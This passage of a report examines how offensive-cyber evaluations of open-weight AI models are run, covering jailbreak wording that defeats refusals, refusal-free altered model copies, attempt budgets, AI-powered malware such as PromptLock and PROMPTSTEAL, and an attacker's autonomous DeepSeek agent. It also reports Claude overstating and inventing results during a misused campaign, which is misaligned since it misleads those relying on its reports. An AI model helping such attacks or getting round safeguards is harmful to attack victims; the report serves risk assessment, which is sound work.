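Ignoring refusals altogether would also be misleading, because they can stop people who lack the skill to get round them. Some evidence comes from Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from a Swiss public research project. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, tested the smaller one on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests of many kinds. Direct requests succeeded 1.3% of the time, but requests that used wording people had devised to defeat refusals succeeded 31.5% of the time. The released model therefore gave little to someone who simply asked. (These figures may not hold for cyber tasks, which are only part of what HarmBench covers.)

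Refusals don't protect against anyone who can find and run a copy of the model altered to remove them. The success rate with refusals included therefore describes what an unskilled person gets from the official release, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to publish the weights.

### Testing altered copies

Because users can alter open weights, Wallace and colleagues tested altered copies of the larger gpt-oss model before its release. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They made one copy that almost never refused and trained others further in biology or cybersecurity.

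After the cyber training, the model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level hacking exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error. No version beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. The team also tried several other ways to raise the model's score, but none added more than four percentage points.

Refusals had not lowered the model's scores on these tests, so removing them could not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up too soon. On a biology test, by contrast, the released model scored zero because it refused. The altered version did better than the human experts, partly because it no longer refused.

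The five simulated networks provide almost no evidence about the effect of the training, because every model, including o3, scored zero on them without hints.

"Worst case" here also means the worst that OpenAI managed to produce. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds and expected that better ones could help.

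OpenAI's internal safety group concluded from these tests that gpt-oss had not reached the company's "High" level of cyber capability, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The tests are weaker evidence about what the release added beyond the models already available, because the team compared gpt-oss with other open models for biology but only with o3 for cybersecurity.

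In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget and without outside help. With eight hours of graphics processor time, which cost less than $36, they raised the success rate of an older open model from the Qwen2.5 family by more than 40% in relative terms. It started at 58%, so it must have ended above 81%.

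Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams counted success. The 58% is the share of tasks the model solved on a single try, while the improved figure counts tasks it solved at least once in several tries. Wallace and colleagues gave their model 12 tries per exercise both before and after training, so their starting score already included the gain from repeated tries. The cheaper study also used easier tasks. Its main test was 36 exercises from a competition for high school students, where a 40% improvement means solving about eight more.

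The gain is still real for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on their own computer, from targets that change after each attempt, such as a login page that locks the account. They count only one try against the second kind. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point about gpt-oss. They estimate that it would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. A well-funded attacker might manage that on private copies of software, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

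Further training can also raise a model's score on one measure and lower it on another. When Wei and colleagues trained a copy for longer, it solved more practice tasks on the first try but fewer over many tries, because its attempts had become more alike. An evaluator looking for the worst case must therefore decide how many tries the attacker gets before choosing the most dangerous altered copy.

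Evaluations in 2026 have followed only part of this approach. Xu and colleagues made a refusal-free copy of every Apertus version they considered releasing, and gave outside evaluators access to these copies. AISI did not specially optimise the open models in its July 2026 comparison, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

### Tries, tokens and money

Wei and colleagues found that the published evaluations they surveyed allowed between 3 tries (Cybench) and 30 (Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They recommend raising the limits on tries and on steps per try until the score stops rising, and publishing the evidence that it has.

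Evaluators can also measure the effect of a smaller budget without running the model again. *Beyond Success Rate* describes replaying the log of each finished run and marking it as a failure if spending passed $0.80 before the model solved the task. Both scores come from the same runs, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference. On Cybench, the lower limit reduced success much more for some models than for others.

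The method can only show the effect of lowering a spending limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score hardly changed under the $0.80 limit, but its original runs already had a low limit, so this doesn't show that the model wouldn't benefit from more spending. On a defensive exercise in the same study, however, extra spending and tool use brought no meaningful improvement.

It also matters whether the budget is set in tokens or in dollars. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs. DeepSeek would compare much better at equal cost than at equal tokens, unless it gets stuck at the same step every time.

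### Output that a program cannot read

An agent's scaffold parses the model's output with an ordinary program that expects commands in a specific format. A model that writes the correct command in the wrong format can fail the whole task.

The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested Apertus 1.5 before release. According to Xu and colleagues, the company judged the models to be of limited use for attacks and well below other common open-weight models. It also found that they did not follow a required structure reliably enough to automate an attack. The developers concluded that nothing in these results should block the release. They published no scores or list of tasks, and did not say whether the findings apply equally to the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models or to the copies without refusals.

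Another result in the same technical report shows how much answer format can affect a score. EuroVLM, another open model, scored 15.8% on questions about diagrams. The checker accepted only the letter of the chosen option, but the model answered about three quarters of the questions in prose. The same answers scored 64.3% with a more tolerant checker.

The developers' own tests of tool calls (requests that a model writes for a program to carry out) leave it unclear what went wrong with Apertus. The larger model got 70.1% right, close to the 71.6% of Llama 3.3, an older open model of the same size. The smaller one got 61.2%, and did worse when a task needed several calls at once. But these tests cover only a single exchange, and an attack may need hundreds in a row. A model that formats 98% of its commands correctly has only a 13% chance of formatting 100 in a row correctly.

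A better scaffold could probably repair much of this. It can detect a malformed command without having the correct one, so it can ignore stray text or prompt the model to try again. If each malformed command gets one independent retry, the 13% rises to 96%. Forcing the model to produce valid syntax from the start is riskier, because Hortea and colleagues found that a strict grammar reduced the share of working programs.

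Repairing malformed output doesn't help when a well-formed command names the wrong machine, or when the model doesn't know what to do next. Orange Cyberdefense's finding of limited usefulness may reflect these weaknesses, in which case it would still hold with a different scaffold. Evaluators could check by saving the model's output and rescoring it with a parser that tolerates formatting errors, as the Apertus team did for EuroVLM. Any remaining failures would be better evidence that the model lacks skill.

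The distinction matters for Apertus because Xu and colleagues describe its limited capability, rather than its refusals, as the main defence against malicious use. If part of that limit is only a formatting problem, someone else's scaffold could remove it.

The way a company hosts a model can also limit its performance. When Apertus 1.5 came out, hosting companies let users turn on either tool calls or step-by-step reasoning, but not both. Reasoning raised the smaller model's score on a broad test of questions with images from 39.8% to 52.2%, but lowered its score on reading charts from 78.7% to 66.0%. An evaluator using a hosted copy may therefore test a combination of settings that someone running the weights themselves would not choose.

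### The gap between open and closed models

All these choices affect comparisons between open and closed models, including the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured on cyber tasks. AISI matched open models with closed models that had similar scores and counted the months between their release dates.

The first comparison used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering. Every model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each. The second used the average number of steps completed in ten runs of The Last Ones.

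| Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None given; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

The last row does not fit the headline, because DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that network than a seven-month-old model that had never led on cyber tasks. It must therefore have been more than seven months behind the leaders there. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks.

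The narrow tasks are also limited, since only eight of the 70 are at expert level. However, the closest closed models were the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, which is some evidence that the token limit did not produce the result.

AISI's finding that the gap has narrowed from an earlier range of six to ten months is plausible, but the earlier and later ranges overlap, the earlier one comes from unpublished tests, and the later one is based on only two models. The cyber gap now looks similar to the gap in AI generally, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts at four to eight months, using external data.

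If closed models improve quickly, an open model can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.6, which came out in February. By AISI's method, that is a gap of about five months, but the best American models were already getting more than 11 steps further on average. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April.

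Kimi K3 is a clear advance on GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI found that it scored eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often stopped after reconnaissance or an early stage of exploitation, while Kimi K3 kept track of the attack for longer and recovered from setbacks. However, Kimi K3 produced no verified solutions on Irregular's harder set of tasks.

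UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The measured gap is therefore a gap in ability. It could be smaller or even reversed for someone a closed model refuses to help, because a weaker open model may help them more.

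## From the test environment to real targets

All the scores so far come from machines that an evaluator prepared, and real targets differ from them in many ways. Some of these differences make the scores overstate how well a model would perform in a real attack, while others make them understate it.

### What the tests assume

The table lists the main assumptions in the ransomware study and the PowerShell study. The last column gives the likely error from reading the score as a forecast of success against a real target.

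| Assumption | Study | Score as a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The malware is already running on the machine | Ransomware | Too high |
| It needs no higher privileges and no access to other machines | Ransomware | Too high for attacks that need either |
| It can reach the language model over the network | Ransomware | Too high |
| Sensitive files have telling names and few files surround them | Ransomware | Too high |
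| No defender responds | Both | Too high |
| Security software is off | PowerShell | Too high |
| The machine already has the tools that some scripts need | PowerShell | Too high |
| No person helps during a run | Ransomware | Too low for an attacker who would help |
| People wrote the plan and some of the code in advance | Ransomware | Too high for the model alone |

Some of the planted files in the ransomware study have names that reveal their contents, such as "Tax_Return_2024_Final.pdf" and "iCloud_Passwords_Export.csv", but people also keep passwords in files called "notes". The number of files also matters because Raz and colleagues limited the models to 8,192 tokens of input at a time. If a file's path takes about 15 tokens, a list of 500 files nearly reaches that limit, and a list of 50,000 would need about 90 times the limit. The scaffold would have to split the longer list, which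 the study did not test.

Pianese and colleagues did more to help the malware run. They installed penetration-testing tools, replayed recorded keystrokes for scripts that log typing, and simulated a network that supplied a dummy program whenever a script tried to download one. A script could therefore appear to work even if the server it relied on had disappeared years ago. The researchers wanted to compare how generated and original scripts behaved. They state that they were not testing whether scripts could evade security products, so their match rates don't show how often the scripts would succeed against protected machines. Switching the security software on could even raise the match rate, because it might stop both scripts at the same early step.

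A defender who responds makes retries much less useful. Without a defender, a model that succeeds on one try in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. If each failed try also has a 30% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack, the chance of success falls to 45%.

Nobody has measured the size of the errors in the table, so they may not cancel out even though they point in different directions. Evaluators could measure some of them by changing one condition at a time, for example by running the same scripts with security software off and then on.

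### The same task on three machines

Even without a defender, a script that works on one machine may fail on another. The cloud security company Netskope tested this in *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025). Netskope had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both hosted models and already old, write Python scripts that detect whether they are running on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). Malware authors want to know this because analysts often use virtual machines as sandboxes. A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer.

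| Machine | Right answer | GPT-4 passes | GPT-3.5-Turbo passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware virtual machine | Virtual | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Amazon cloud desktop | Virtual | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Physical computer | Not virtual | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

An evaluator with only the VMware machine would have put GPT-4's reliability at 50%, and one with only the cloud desktop at 15%.

The high scores on the physical computer are misleading, because a script that always reports "not virtual" would pass there every time. GPT-4's scripts reported "virtual" in 3 of 20 cases on the cloud desktop and failed in 2 of 20 on the physical computer. If those two failures were wrong results and not crashes, the scripts barely distinguished the two machines.

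In a preliminary test, GPT-5 passed 18 times out of 20 on the cloud desktop. Netskope concludes that reliability is improving rapidly, but it gives no GPT-5 result for the physical computer. Both results are needed to show an improvement, because a script that always answered "virtual" would have scored 20 out of 20 on the cloud desktop.

Netskope sells protection against this kind of threat, which is a reason to be cautious about its forecasts. But its main finding, that the older models' code was too unreliable for attackers to depend on, goes against its commercial interest.

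### How a prototype became malware "in the wild"

In August 2025 ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. It had found the samples on VirusTotal, and they used the smaller gpt-oss model. ESET described PromptLock as a proof of concept in its press release of 27 August, and its researchers had not seen it used in any attack.

The samples came from the New York University team. Lead author Md Raz told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded its prototype during final testing. On 3 September ESET added a note to its announcement saying that the team had contacted it and that the prototype "closely resembles" the samples. NYU Tandon is more definite, titling its own account *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

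A later NYU Tandon page, *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, says that ESET at first mistook the prototype for an active threat. This is a little unfair given the press release, although calling the prototype the "first AI-powered ransomware" made it easy for others to make that mistake.

Pianese and colleagues repeat the mistake in their 2026 paper, which lists PromptLock among malware samples "found in the wild". They also cite it in describing one of their two hypothetical attackers, who may run a compressed language model on the victim's computer. In the university's experiments, however, the model ran on a separate server with two powerful graphics processors. ESET had written that the malware used the model "locally", which may explain the confusion.

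Anyone who counts the ransomware study as laboratory evidence and PromptLock as a real incident is counting the same program twice.

Raz also told CyberScoop that the prototype evaded all the major antivirus vendors. This is weak evidence that a real attack would go undetected, because the uploaded file contained instructions for a model and little of the harmful code that the model would later write. Security software on a victim's machine could still react when that code ran.

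### What investigators have seen

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five malware families with AI features. It classes two, including PromptLock, as experimental and the other three as "observed in operations". Only two of those three use a model to do part of the attack. The third, FRUITSHELL, contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools.

The clearest case is PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine in June 2025. It queried the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder for commands to collect system information and copy documents, ran the commands without checking them, and sent the results to the attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations.

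Investigators recovered the malware and its requests to the model, so its design is well established. Google infers that the attackers probably used stolen credentials to reach the model. It does not report how often the generated commands worked, so the case shows that attackers are willing to rely on an open-weight model but provides no estimate of fidelity. The malware reached Qwen through the hosting company Hugging Face, which could have cut off that access even though the model's weights are openly available.

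Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger campaign, which involved a closed model. The company detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude's coding tool to try to break into about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but security specialists were sceptical, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. One reason for caution is that Anthropic's records may not include all of the human work, since the company can't necessarily see what people do outside Claude.

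Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by listing login details that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which may take considerable effort on a real network.

Counts of malware samples are harder to interpret than individual cases. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples with some connection to AI for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers. Most of the others were research code, security tests or ordinary malware with AI branding.

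Unit 42 concludes that about 97% of the samples exist only in places such as sandboxes and research collections. But its records from customers' computers end in June 2025, two months before PromptLock appeared, so any sample that attackers first used after June would count as unseen. The collection also includes only samples that somebody had already found and linked to AI, so it would miss an attacker's private tools.

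The 12 that did reach customers are weak evidence about generated attacks too. Most are versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that researchers believe was written partly with a model's help. At least one other is in the collection only because it arrived alongside AI-themed bait.

### Attackers with open-weight models in 2026

*Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the most detailed case from 2026. An attacker's AI agent misconfigured a file server and exposed its own logs, which Unit 42 studied. The attacker gave the agent instructions through a messaging app. The agent, which used a DeepSeek model for reasoning, searched for exposed servers, downloaded published attack code and tried it without further help.

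In one session the agent identified 84 servers running vulnerable software and judged that only one might be open to attack. Its attack on that server failed because the server lacked a setting the attack required. The agent then compared other published flaws by severity and by the number of servers affected, and chose a new target. None of its autonomous attacks succeeded. The person running the agent also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded three times, always through the same flaw in one product.

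Unit 42 called the automated workflow "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", but "end-to-end" is too strong because the agent didn't complete any attack. The logs do show it moving sensibly from one phase to the next and changing course after a failure, which is good evidence of coherence.

Other evidence from 2026 requires more inference. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an exploit that criminals planned to use on a large scale against a previously unknown flaw. Google has high confidence that AI helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. Its published reasons are features of the code, such as textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, and it names no other model, so it's unclear whether the model was open or closed. The same report describes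 a suspected Chinese group using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform, but gives no outcome for either.

The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 has obtained scripts and logs from Chinese state-linked groups, NDTV reports in *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third used a Chinese model to attack a Taiwanese company's email system, but the researchers could say only that the model was "likely" DeepSeek.

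TeamT5 says that such groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. This fits the idea that models mainly help attackers work faster and at larger scale. However, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the models from that of other changes, such as more staff or new orders from the government.

These attackers were not using the open models with the best laboratory scores. TeamT5 attributes DeepSeek's popularity to its low cost and weak safeguards, and had recorded no incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result that Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. Evaluators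 who want to know what attackers can do now should therefore test cheap models as well as the strongest ones.

### Compared with what?

A baseline is the result on the same task without the model. It may come from an existing program, a person, or a person using that program.

The ransomware study has no baseline. Ordinary ransomware already copies and encrypts files with code written and tested beforehand, so a model that does this in most runs may be less reliable. For picking out sensitive files, a simple baseline would be a program that searches file names for a few keywords. If it found six of the ten planted files, the smaller model's average of 63% would be almost no improvement.

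Raz and colleagues make an economic argument instead. They estimate that a complete run uses 23,000 tokens and would cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices. They contrast this with the cost of the staff and infrastructure behind traditional ransomware, but those staff also break into networks and negotiate ransoms, which the prototype doesn't do. It would be fairer to compare the prototype with an ordinary program that does the same work on a machine it has already infected, and that program costs almost nothing to run.

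Pianese and colleagues ran the original malware, which provides a reference for behaviour. The originals are a demanding baseline for uplift because many came from public collections, so an attacker who wants one of those scripts can simply download it. A model would add more on tasks for which no ready-made script exists, and a test of uplift should concentrate on those.

PROMPTSTEAL raises the same question, since its makers could have written the commands into the malware themselves. Google's report does not show that getting them from a model worked better.

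The DeepSeek case allows a rough comparison between the agent and the person directing it, although they attacked different systems through different flaws. The person succeeded in 3 of 460 manual attacks, a rate of about 0.65%. An agent with the same success rate would have a 58% chance of failing against all 84 servers. The agent's failure in that session is therefore poor evidence that it was worse than the person.

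The agent may still have been useful. Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. An evaluator could test this estimate by giving experienced people the same list of servers and timing them.

A better experiment would give four groups the same task, machines, time limit and checker. Suppose an existing tool succeeds on 60 of 100 machines, the model on 70, a person with the tool on 80, and a person with both on 85. The model succeeds on ten more machines than the tool, but giving it to a person who already has the tool adds only five. If it also cuts the person's time from ten hours per machine to four, the person achieves about 2.7 times as many successes per hour. An evaluator who recorded only success rates would miss most of that benefit.
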